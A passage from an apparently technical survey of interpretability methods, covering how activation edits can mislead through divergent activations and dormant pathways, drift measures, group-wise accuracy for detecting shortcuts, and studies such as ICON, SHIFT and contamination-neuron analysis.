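| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the predicted class from B to A, so an experimenter looking only at the prediction would count both as successes. But the first edit works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural activation, so it provides no evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

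One possible safeguard is to move the edited activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class-A activations. In this example, unit 3 then becomes inactive and the score returns to 0, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that the effect came from divergence. But the safeguard is too strict. It moves both edited activations to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), so it also cancels the second edit, which worked through the same unit as a natural A. The network does not classify that point as A, even though it is the average of the two natural A activations.

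A divergent activation can also cause a *dormant change*, which appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context value that counts towards C. After the first edit, the network predicts A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the edit, the network never predicts C when the context value is below 1. An experimenter who tested only low context values would see nothing unusual, and testing every context is not feasible.

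### The dormant-pathway illusion

The concern about hidden pathways became prominent with *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), which showed that a swap can change the output exactly as expected even when the directions it uses play no part in the network's normal computation.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third:

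y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The third entry carries x to the output. The first entry also contains x but does not affect the output. The second entry is *dormant*, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if something changed it.

Let the recipient be x = 1, with activation (1, 0, 1), and the donor x = 5, with activation (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third entry gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Swapping only the first or only the second entry leaves the output at 1. Now swap along the direction halfway between the first and second entries, (1, 1, 0)/√2:

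1. The difference between donor and recipient is (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding it to the recipient gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The swap uses variation in an entry that does not affect the output to switch on an entry that is normally inactive, so it only appears to have found where the network stores x.

Measuring the distance to natural activations would not reveal the problem, because the misleading result is closer to them than the correct one. All natural activations have the form (t, 0, t), so the misleading result (3, 2, 1) is about 2.45 from the nearest one, and the correct result (1, 0, 5) is about 2.83 away. The divergence in (1, 0, 5) does not affect the later computation, but the divergence in (3, 2, 1) produces the whole effect.

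Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. Each sentence named two people and then repeated one name as the giver of an object, and the model had to supply the other name as the receiver. They used DAS to find a direction inside one of the model's MLP layers that seemed to encode the order of the names. Swapping the activation's component along this direction between sentences reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction was only 13.5%. Swapping the layer's entire activation increased the preference by 8%.

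They also found a direction in the *residual stream* (the running total to which every layer adds its output) that passed the same tests. Swapping along it reduced the model's preference by 140.7% on average, enough to reverse it. The reduction was still 127.5% when they removed the part of the direction that the relevant later attention heads ignore, and 123.6% when they swapped the whole activation.

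In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that removing the ignored part can also make a correct direction look wrong. In the copying network, the third entry is the correct place to intervene, but part of that direction has no effect on the output because changes in the second and third entries can cancel out. With this part removed, the swap raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect. Wu and colleagues also considered the GPT-2 evidence weak, because swapping along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases.

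The objection weakens the test that removes the ignored part, but not the comparison with a swap of the whole layer. Suppose the first two entries of the copying network belong to one layer and the third bypasses it. Swapping the whole layer gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, but swapping along one direction inside the layer changes the output to 5. The same mismatch occurred in GPT-2's MLP layer. The mismatch would be consistent with a genuine signal only if another part of the layer normally cancelled that signal, which Makelov and colleagues consider unlikely. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

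### Training swaps to stay close to natural activations

If an experimenter uses DAS to choose the directions for a swap, they can include a penalty for divergence in the search. Grant and colleagues did this with a *counterfactual latent loss*. For each swap, they collected natural activations with the combination of concept values that the swap was supposed to create. They averaged these activations to get a target, h*, and penalised the distance between the edited activation h′ and the target:

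L = ½‖h′ − h*‖² − ½ cos(h′, h*).

The cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small amount of this loss reduced divergence without making the swaps less successful.

On artificial activations with ten classes, they tested a version of the loss that penalises only the directions carrying the concepts. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the success rate of the swaps rose from 99.7% to 99.9%. Directions found with the new loss also worked better on classes not used in the search. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence predicted better transfer (R² = 0.73), but the runs used different losses, so this correlation does not establish that lower divergence caused the better transfer.

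The loss requires labelled examples of the combinations that the swaps should create, and the language model's dataset contained so few that Grant and colleagues had to generate more. The loss also reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and they caution that a hidden pathway may remain even when the divergence is smaller. The target is also an average, so it may itself be unnatural, as with the two class-A activations.

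### Measuring the drift

Most edits do not come with such a penalty, so the experimenter has to check afterwards how far they moved the activation. Some simple measures are:

- The *norm ratio*, ‖h′‖/‖h‖, compares the length of the edited activation with that of the original. It is 1 if the length is unchanged.
- The *cosine similarity*, h′·h/(‖h′‖‖h‖), compares their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way.
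- The *nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from h′ to the closest activation in a large collection of natural ones.

The norm ratio and cosine similarity usually compare the edited activation with the original, so they measure the size of the change rather than whether the result is natural. The wing-over-water patch (6, 7) shows the difference. The natural activations are this patch, the water patches (6, 2) and (4, 2), and the feather patches (1, 4) and (1, 6):

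| Edit | New activation | Norm ratio | Cosine similarity | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the water | (1, 5) | 0.55 | 0.87 | 1.0 |
| Halving the water | (3.5, 6) | 0.75 | 0.98 | 2.5 |
| Doubling the water | (11, 9) | 1.54 | 0.98 | 5.4 |

Zeroing changes the direction most but produces an almost typical feather patch. Doubling barely changes the direction but moves the activation far from all the natural ones. Rescaling edited activations to their original length, as Vitry and colleagues did, fixes the norm ratio at 1 but does not make the combination of concepts any more natural.

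To interpret any of these numbers, the experimenter should compute the same measure between natural activations at the same layer and position, and check whether the values for edited activations fall within, say, the middle 90% of the results. A fixed threshold can be badly wrong. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a software library that flags activations whose Mahalanobis distance is above 2. This distance measures how far an activation is from the average, relative to the natural spread in each direction. If natural activations follow the bell-shaped distribution that the library fits, their typical distance is about the square root of the number of entries. That is about 28 for an activation with 768 entries, so nearly every natural activation would exceed the threshold.

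The library then labels a flagged edit harmless if it has less than 10% of the effect of the original difference, and pernicious otherwise. This rule cannot distinguish a hidden pathway from a concept the network uses, because both can have large effects.

### Two neighbouring tokens with similar drift

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) compared drift with natural variation in the language model Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then had it choose a phrase such as "almost certain" to describe its confidence. They suspected that the model stores its confidence at the line break right after the answer, and used the token after the line break as a control.

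In one experiment, researchers replaced the input vectors of the answer's words with averages, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest level. They then restored the original activation at a single token. At layer 25, restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered effectively none (−1.4%).

The drift was similar at both tokens. The cosine similarity between the original and disrupted activations was 0.999 at each, and the norm ratios were 0.94 and 0.98. Across 3,000 questions, the middle 90% of natural pairs had cosine similarities of 0.998 to 0.999 and norm ratios of about 0.90 to 1.10. Replacing either token's activation with an average also caused similar drift, but only replacing the line break's activation disrupted the confidence rating. This is good evidence against general disruption, because if edits of this size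 simply confused the model, editing the control token should have affected the rating too.

The claim that all the edits stayed within natural variation has weaker support. Kumaran and colleagues also steered the model by adding a high- or low-confidence vector. When the vector was 6% of the activation's length, the cosine similarities were within or at the edge of the natural range. At 15%, they were between 0.992 and 0.995, below the 5th percentile of natural pairs at both tokens. Small differences in cosine similarity can matter when almost all natural activations point in nearly the same direction. A cosine of 0.992 corresponds to an angle of about 7.3 degrees, compared with 3.6 degrees for 0.998.

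The check also covered only one token at a time, so it could miss unnatural combinations of activations across tokens. In the restoration experiment, the inserted activation was natural, since the model had computed it for the same question and answer. But the activations at other tokens still carried the effects of the averaged answer, and no real text would produce that combination.

The study gives another example of an activation that looks natural but may not be neutral. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations for the line break over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers, and the length and direction of the average were well within the natural range. But they warn against treating it as a state of medium confidence, just as the average of the word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" does not mean "mediocre".

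### Pathways that drift checks miss

The control token helps rule out general disruption, but an edit can also have a specific effect through a hidden pathway. In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful edits work this way. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created cases where the answer was known by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she". Without an edit, the pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the models' normal behaviour did not change. After each edit, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see whether the result depended on them.

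Liu and Chen then tested whether distance from natural activations could identify misleading edits, which had produced the expected answer through a planted pathway. They scored each measure by how often it placed a misleading edit farther from the natural activations than a genuine success, so guessing would score 0.5. In the pronoun task, the nearest-neighbour distance and a related measure scored 0.21 to 0.46. The misleading edits were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were, as in the copying network. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on either task. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways could change the network's answer with a small edit, while genuine successes often needed a larger one.

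Searching for effective directions made the problem worse. In models with pathways visible in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes in the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in the later layers during the search reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, but also lowered the success rate somewhat.

The later layers also provided a better check. Liu and Chen reran each edited example while keeping every later neuron within the range it has on natural inputs with the same output. If much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared, the edit had depended on unnatural activity. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Versions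 of the test that also check combinations did better in most cases but still failed on the pronoun task in the largest Qwen model.

In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful edits of the standard kinds depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This suggests that the most visible kind of hidden pathway is rare, since the same test caught 80% to 94% of the planted pathways of that kind. But it caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that used only unnatural combinations, so it cannot show that those are rare. Qwen2.5 7B was an exception. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions in which the activations vary most, DAS seldom succeeded, but about 30% of its successful edits to the choice between "is" and "are" depended on neurons outside their normal range.

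## What changes in accuracy show about shortcuts

Even if an edit changes only the intended cluster and leaves an activation that resembles a natural one, a drop in accuracy can have several explanations. In the two-signal model, replacing the cue with its mean lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%. The model may have lost a shortcut or information about the task itself, or the edit may have damaged it in some general way.

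### Accuracy on aligned and conflicting examples

Splitting the test data helps tell these explanations apart. In *aligned* examples, the cue agrees with the true label, as with a waterbird on water, and in *conflicting* examples it disagrees. The two-signal model relies on its cue, so it is right on every aligned example and wrong on every conflicting one. After mean replacement, it uses only the core signal and is right on 80% of examples in each group.

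| Predictions | Average accuracy | Aligned (90% of examples) | Conflicting (10%) | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean replacement of the cue | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Zeroing the cue | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Average accuracy hides the difference because it weights each group by its size. For mean replacement, the change is 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 80 = −10 points. If only 80% of the examples were aligned, the two terms would cancel and the average would stay at 80%, even though the edit reversed 32% of the predictions.

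If an edit lowers accuracy on aligned examples and raises it on conflicting ones, the model was probably using a shortcut, because the cue was helping it on the aligned examples and misleading it on the conflicting ones. If accuracy falls in both groups, the edit probably removed task information or caused general damage. For instance, a model that used only the core signal would drop from 80% to 50% accuracy in both groups if it lost that signal.

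A rise in accuracy on conflicting examples shows that the edited model still distinguishes the classes by some other means only if accuracy ends up clearly above chance. A model that starts at 0% on these examples cannot get worse, so almost any disruption will improve its score. Zeroing the cue makes the two-signal model answer −1 every time, which raises its accuracy on conflicting examples to 50%. Replacing its answers with coin flips would have the same effect.

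The same pattern appears on real images. Wang and Lu tested classifiers on ordinary images and on images without the cue. This changes the input rather than the activation, but one reads the accuracies in the same way. The figures are averages over two networks:

| Dataset | Images | Average accuracy | Aligned | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | original | 96.8% | 98.1% | 75.8% |
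| Waterbirds | cue removed | 94.1% | 93.0% | 85.7% |
| UrbanCars | original | 94.7% | 98.3% | 47.7% |
| UrbanCars | cue removed | 91.9% | 90.7% | 63.8% |

Removing the cue lowered the classifiers' average accuracy by almost three points. But it raised worst-group accuracy by 9.9 points on Waterbirds and 16.1 on UrbanCars, to well above the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the drop in accuracy on aligned images may come from traces of the image editing rather than from the missing cue.

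*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) averages accuracy across groups, giving rare and common groups equal weight. By this measure, mean replacement raises the two-signal model's accuracy from 50% to 80%.

Small groups make these figures uncertain. If 95% of images are aligned, a test set of 1,000 contains about 50 conflicting ones, and an accuracy of 80% on 50 images has a standard error of almost 6 points. Delzer and Bender warn that with so few examples, group accuracy is an unreliable basis for choosing models or settings. If the correlation is perfect, ordinary data contain no conflicting examples. Fel and colleagues therefore built a test set for their perfectly correlated version of Waterbirds that showed each of 256 birds on both backgrounds.

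When there are only two classes, every error on a conflicting example matches the answer that the cue suggests, so errors from following the cue look the same as other errors. Tasks with more possible outcomes can separate them. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, and whose training data pairs each instruction with a visual cue. The tests pair instructions with the wrong cues, and the *shortcut rate* is the share of attempts in which the robot pursues the task that the cue suggests instead of the instructed one. Attempts that are neither successes nor shortcuts are other kinds of failure. If an edit lowers the shortcut rate without raising the success rate, it has probably removed the cue's influence but also disabled the model.

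### Changed predictions and logit change

The *changed-prediction rate* is the share of inputs for which the edit changes the predicted class. The change in accuracy is the share of predictions that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong, so its size cannot exceed the changed-prediction rate. For instance, mean replacement in the two-signal model changes 26% of predictions but lowers accuracy by only 10 percentage points.

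Computing the share of changed predictions requires no true labels, so an auditor can do it on any collection of ordinary inputs. This share is more informative than accuracy when corrections and new errors cancel out, or when a model switches from one wrong class to another. But it doesn't show whether predictions improved or got worse. Replacing the two-signal model's predictions with coin flips would change half of them, more than mean replacement does, without revealing anything about a shortcut. Accuracy by group is better for determining whether the cue helps or misleads the model.

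Both measures miss effects that are too small to change a label. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*, and predicts the class with the highest one. Wang and Lu measure the *logit change*

Δ = z_c(original) − z_c(without the cue),

where c is the class predicted from the original image and z_c is its logit. For an edit to the activation, the second term is the logit after the edit. A positive value means that the cue supported the prediction.

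In the two-signal model, the score c + 4a − 2 can serve as the logit for class +1, and its negative as the logit for class −1. Replacing the cue with its mean lowers the predicted class's logit by 2 on every example, although only 26% of the predicted labels change. Replacing the core signal with its mean, 0, changes no labels, but the predicted class's logit falls by 1 on 74% of examples and rises by 1 on the other 26%. The average fall is only 0.48 because the rises partly cancel the falls, so the average absolute change is worth reporting as well.

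Logit change suits confident networks, small edits and small datasets, because every example contributes to it. Adding the same number to all logits leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so a fall in one logit matters only relative to the others. The gap between the top class's logit and the next highest is often a safer measure. Networks also differ in the scale of their logits, so a change of 2 may mean much more in one network than in another.

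### Shortcut concepts in a biased and an unbiased model

These distinctions matter for interpreting *Representation Is Not Reliance* (Gröbner, Arnold and Clement, 2026), a paper for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It is about image models whose accuracy drops sharply on new data. Gröbner and colleagues applied automated concept discovery to a model trained on data with a shortcut, then looked for visual patterns that might carry the shortcut.

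The discovered concepts predicted the label on data with the shortcut correlation, but not on shifted data. Gröbner and colleagues defined each concept by example images, so they could look for the same concepts in a second model, trained without the shortcut bias. The concepts were still separable in that model and still occupied coherent regions of the image. They also predicted the label there when the evaluation data had the shortcut correlation again.

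The loss of predictive value under shift reflects the data more than the model. In the two-signal example, the cue predicts the label correctly in 90% of ordinary examples and 50% of shifted ones, whether or not a model uses it. The loss does help confirm that a discovered concept tracks the shortcut and not the intended feature, which should remain predictive. The result for the second model supports the same reading, because the concepts regained their predictive value there even though its training had no shortcut bias. A network can evidently represent a shortcut pattern clearly without having learned it as a shortcut.

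Gröbner and colleagues could follow the concepts through most of the network's layers. The concepts weakened only in the final stage, where the network pools information from different positions before classifying the image. An edit at the pattern's position may still not work at all those depths. Wang and Lu found that their swaps stopped undoing the cue's effect well before the last layers, and they note that a cue can remain detectable at a position that no longer controls the decision.

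The evidence on reliance itself comes from targeted interventions, which showed that localized image regions carried the shortcuts and that weakening the shortcuts changed what the predictions relied on. Gröbner and colleagues conclude that shortcut behaviour depends on whether a network encodes a cue, how it organises the cue, and when and where the cue affects the prediction.

### Estimating importance without editing activations

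Interventions take effort, and an auditor with dozens of candidate concepts may first want to know which ones to test. Rane and colleagues developed ICON, short for *independent canonical concepts*, for this purpose. It estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains once the other concepts and the outcome are taken into account:

1. Collect activations for a few hundred or more examples with labels for every concept and for the outcome.
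2. Find a weighted sum of the activation's entries and a weighted sum of the labels that vary together as strongly as possible.
3. Subtract what this pair explains, and repeat until a new pair adds almost nothing.
4. For each pair, rank the labels by their weight and credit each one only with variation that higher-ranked labels have not already explained.

The resulting shares, including a share that no label explains, add up to 1 at every layer. The last step protects against misleading correlations. Suppose a direction in the activation responds only to the image of a microscope lens, and a timestamp appears on nearly the same photographs, with a correlation of 0.95. By itself, the timestamp would explain 0.95², or about 90%, of the variation that the lens explains. Once that variation is credited to the lens, the timestamp explains nothing more.

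Rane and colleagues tested this by training ten skin-cancer classifiers, with the lens in 0% to 90% of the melanoma training images. ICON's estimate of the lens's importance in the final scores rose from about 0% in the clean network to 43% in the network with the strongest shortcut. Both the clean network and one trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images encoded the lens in their early layers, because it was visible in the audit images. The clean network filtered it out over the last few layers, while the other network carried it through to the output.

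Linear probes and *concept activation vectors*, which measure a network's sensitivity along a direction associated with a concept, distinguished the two networks much less clearly. Both also flagged artifacts that a network had never learned. In the clean network, probes gave the lens more importance as its presence became more correlated with melanoma in the audit data, while ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers at every correlation level. When Rane and colleagues added timestamps that no network had seen in training, ICON again gave them less than 1%. One kind of concept vector gave the timestamp about 9% of the total importance, and another gave it between 0.5% and 11%, with large jumps between similar audit sets.

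ICON results suggested that a network trained to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans relied mainly on the person's sex. The network's accuracy was 60.0%, where chance was 50%. After Rane and colleagues retrained it on a subsample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. Retraining on less data could account for some of the loss, but the correlation of 0.23 between sex and drinking in the original data also suggests that the network relied on sex. With equal numbers of men and women, that correlation would let a rule based on sex alone reach about 61.5% accuracy, so the network may have learned little else.

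A second network estimated age from brain scans with an average error of 2.89 years. Probes ranked employment status and sex highest after age, whereas ICON scored every concept other than age at 0.4% or less. Rane and colleagues were able to build shifted test sets for six of the eight concepts that the two methods ranked highest. The average error changed by at most 0.07 years on these sets, so the results did not support the probes' rankings.

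ICON still measures association. In simulated images with known answers, its error at two internal layers was 0.34 and 0.22, on a scale from 0 (exact) to 1 (complete disagreement). The best alternatives had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. ICON assumes that networks encode concepts linearly, and it can only assess labeled concepts. Its rule for shared variation may also understate the network's use of a concept that is correlated with a stronger one.

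A concept's share of the variation in a model's score can also differ from the share of decisions it determines. Dividing the variation in the two-signal model's score by the same rule gives the cue 89% and the core signal 11%, although the core signal never decides a prediction. Rane and colleagues themselves recommend using targeted tests to check the concepts that ICON singles out.

### Neurons behind inflated benchmark scores

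A language model whose training data included questions from a benchmark may take a shortcut by recalling their answers, and its score will then overstate its ability. Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, looked for the neurons responsible for this shortcut. They trained two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, on various mixtures of data. Some mixtures contained half the test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and others contained none.

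They first looked for neurons whose activations differed most between contaminated and uncontaminated models on the same questions. They then edited groups of 512 neurons with a kind of swap in which the donor is another model rather than another input. As the tested model writes its answer, each selected neuron takes the value that it has in the base model, the version before the extra training, on the same text. The *causal score* of a group of neurons is

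C = (A_con − A′_con) + 1 − (A_un − A′_un),

where A is accuracy before the edit and A′ accuracy after it, for a contaminated and an uncontaminated model. A group with no effect on either model scores 1. The score is higher if the edit hurts the contaminated model and lower if it hurts the uncontaminated one.

Zhu and colleagues selected the 5,000 highest-ranking neurons, between 1% and 1.5% of each model's total, and tested the models on the leaked half of GSM8K:

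| Extra training | LLaMA2-7B before | LLaMA2-7B after | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.5% | 18.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| General instructions only | 20.2% | 21.5% | 42.5% | 43.0% |
| Test questions, seen once | 40.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| Test questions, seen five times | 80.0% | 30.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% |
| GSM8K's official training questions | 35.0% | 28.5% | 49.6% | 45.3% |

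For LLaMA2-7B, comparing the model that saw the test questions five times with the one trained on general instructions gives a causal score of 0.498 + 1 + 0.013, or about 1.51.

This case has no conflicting examples, because a correctly remembered answer is always right. Removing the shortcut can therefore only lower accuracy on the leaked questions, so ruling out a loss of mathematical skill requires other comparisons. The stable scores of the uncontaminated models are weaker evidence against such a loss than they seem, because the edit inserts values from the base model, and the model trained on general instructions already scored close to the base model. On LLaMA2-7B, even an edit that turned that model back into the base model would have lowered its score by less than two points.

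MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, provides better evidence. The LLaMA model trained on general instructions scored 59.7% on it, far above the base model's 45.9%, and still scored 58.6% after the edit. Across all the LLaMA models tested, MMLU scores changed by at most 1.7 points. Scores on MAWPS, a mathematics benchmark, changed by up to 5.4 points, but some rose and others fell.

Zhu and colleagues chose the neurons partly because editing them lowered contaminated scores on GSM8K, so this selection partly explains the falls in the table. The search did not use leaked MAWPS questions, but editing the same neurons in a LLaMA model that had seen those questions five times still lowered its MAWPS score from 83.2% to 38.5%. In a model trained on a different mathematics benchmark, the edit lowered the MAWPS score only from 37.8% to 37.0%.

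The model trained on GSM8K's official training questions is harder to judge. Zhu and colleagues attribute its drop in accuracy to losing the unfair advantage of knowing the benchmark's format. But the training also taught it something more generally useful, since it scored 24.6% on a separate set of mathematics problems, compared with 16.7% for the base model. Its MAWPS score rose from 39.9% to 45.2% after the edit, which is evidence against a general loss of skill. Whether familiarity with a format is a shortcut depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

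### Removing gender from a biography classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) asked whether a person could remove a shortcut without any data in which the shortcut fails. They trained a linear classifier to predict profession from the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. All professors in the training data were men and all nurses were women, so gender predicted the profession perfectly.

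Their method, SHIFT (*Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming*), first finds the sparse autoencoder features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the training data. A person then looks at the texts on which each feature is most active and the words it makes more likely, and decides whether the feature is relevant to the task. Of these 67 features, Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant, many of them related to gender, and set those 55 to zero. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

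They reported how often the predictions matched the person's true profession and how often they matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as "male". Because the four groups are equally large, accuracy on aligned and conflicting biographies can be calculated from these two percentages. Aligned accuracy is the sum of the two percentages minus 50, and conflicting accuracy is profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 50.

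| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Aligned | Conflicting | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 features set to zero | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons replaced with means | 75.5% | 73.2% | 98.7% | 52.3% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

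Zeroing the features lowered accuracy on aligned biographies by about 7 points and raised it on conflicting ones by 60, to far above chance. This is the expected result of removing a shortcut while leaving most of the task information in place. A test using only biographies like those in the training data would have shown just the 7-point fall. The features chosen by human judgement also did better than 55 features chosen by their measured effect on gender predictions, a method that requires gender labels. Both sets gave a profession accuracy of 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was only 62.9% with the second set.

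Editing the neurons worked less well, even though Marks and colleagues had used the balanced data to choose them. Accuracy on conflicting biographies rose only to about 52% and accuracy on aligned ones hardly changed, so the edit left much of the classifier's reliance on gender in place.

Other researchers later re-examined the experiment and found that much of the effect came from features close to individual words. Zeroing only the 10 features at the model's *embedding*, the first stage, which turns each word or word fragment into a vector, gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%. Zeroing only the other 45 features gave a profession accuracy of 84% and a worst-group accuracy of 58.5%. Either set alone produces most of the gain in overall accuracy, so their effects overlap and cannot be added.

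They also deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained a new classifier on an early layer. It reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group, without a sparse autoencoder. The finding that the original classifier relied on gender still stands, but that classifier may have responded largely to words like "she" rather than to an abstract representation of gender. The task is therefore a weak test of whether SHIFT can find shortcuts that a word list can't capture.

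This weakness affects later uses of the task. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates SHIFT and turns it into a score for comparing autoencoders:

(A_edited − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original),

where A is profession accuracy on balanced data and A_balanced belongs to a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. The original SHIFT result gives 26.6/31.1, or 0.86. Zeroing only the 10 embedding features gives 0.76, so a method could score well by finding little more than pronouns. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares SHIFT with a newer way of selecting features on three language models and finds similar profession accuracy. Similar scores on this task are weak evidence that two methods would do equally well on a less obvious shortcut.

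### When reliance counts as a shortcut

A drop in accuracy after an edit shows that the network relies on a concept if the edit changed that concept and little else, and if equally large edits to control clusters do not have the same effect. The concept is a shortcut only if it is also not part of the intended task, which accuracy figures cannot establish.

Suppose the biography classifier had been meant to identify a person's gender, with profession as the unwanted cue. The edit and the predictions would be the same, but accuracy at identifying gender would fall from 87.4% to 54.0%, and from 75.5% to 15.5% on conflicting biographies. Zeroing the same 55 features would have ruined the classifier, because they would carry the information the task needs.

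If two concepts predict the training labels equally well, the labels cannot determine which one is the shortcut. Fel and colleagues note that in their perfectly correlated version of Waterbirds, the labels give no reason to prefer the bird to the background. They treat the choice as an additional requirement that a person imposes on the model. Formal definitions of a shortcut need such a requirement too. For example, *When Listening Becomes Easier* defines a shortcut as reliance on a task-irrelevant cue in place of the instruction, so someone must first decide which cues are irrelevant.

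A shortcut can also be a reliable predictor. Marks and colleagues stress that unintended signals are a problem because nobody intended the model to use them, however well they predict the label. In the brain-scan data, sex was correlated with binge drinking and could still help predict it in similar groups of people. It was a shortcut because Rane and colleagues were looking for a sign of drinking in the brain. Sex might be an acceptable predictor for someone who only wanted to estimate who drinks heavily.

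Delzer and Bender point out that, within a single model, a concept may be a misleading cue for one class and part of a valid decision for another. An edit that removes the concept from every input could then raise accuracy on conflicting examples of the first class and lower it on all examples of the second, so the experimenter has to look at each class separately before deciding what the model should stop using.

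## How an intervention can mislead, and which controls help

An edit can lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to the concept being tested, or leave accuracy unchanged even though the network relies on that concept. Divergent activations and dormant pathways explain some of these misleading results, but others occur even when every edited activation looks natural.

### Damage that any edit would cause

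Any large enough change to an activation may lower accuracy, whatever it removes. An experimenter can measure this general damage by making a control edit of the same size in the same place, but unrelated to the concept. On the wing-over-water patch (6, 7), mean replacement of the water adds (−2.5, −1), which moves the patch to (3.5, 6). Swapping the two entries gives (−1, −2.5), a change of the same length in another direction, which moves the patch to (5, 4.5). If such control edits lower accuracy as much as mean replacement does over many patches, the drop is not evidence that the network relies on water.

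Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, made this comparison in MambaVision, a family of image classifiers. Its later stages contain attention blocks and Mamba blocks, which process the image patches as a sequence. Kousar and Zia replaced the output of one block at a time with its mean and measured accuracy on 50,000 photographs. As a control, they applied the same change with its entries shuffled, using ten different shuffles for each block.

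In the smallest model, which has 12 such blocks, mean replacement lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points. An attention block caused the largest drop, so a standard analysis would rank it as the most important block. But shuffled edits to the same block lowered accuracy by 1.29 points. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the shuffled edits did 0.016 points more damage than the real ones. Kousar and Zia decided before the main runs to treat differences of up to 0.10 points as negligible, because failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two edits are equally harmful. The 90% interval ran from 0.044 points more damage by the shuffled edits to 0.016 points more by the real ones, well within that limit.

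A shuffled control is useful only if its effect sometimes differs from that of the real edit. It did in two vision transformers without Mamba blocks, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, where some real edits did up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more damage, respectively, than the shuffled ones. MambaVision showed less of a difference partly because removing one of its blocks does little harm, 0.34 points on average compared with 2.10 for DeiT-Small and 1.66 for Swin-T. Kousar and Zia therefore also scaled the differences by the total damage, so that 0 means the shuffled edits reproduce all of it. The scaled difference was 0.20 for MambaVision, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. MambaVision is therefore not unusual among networks of its kind, but ranking its blocks by damage gives poor evidence about what each block computes.

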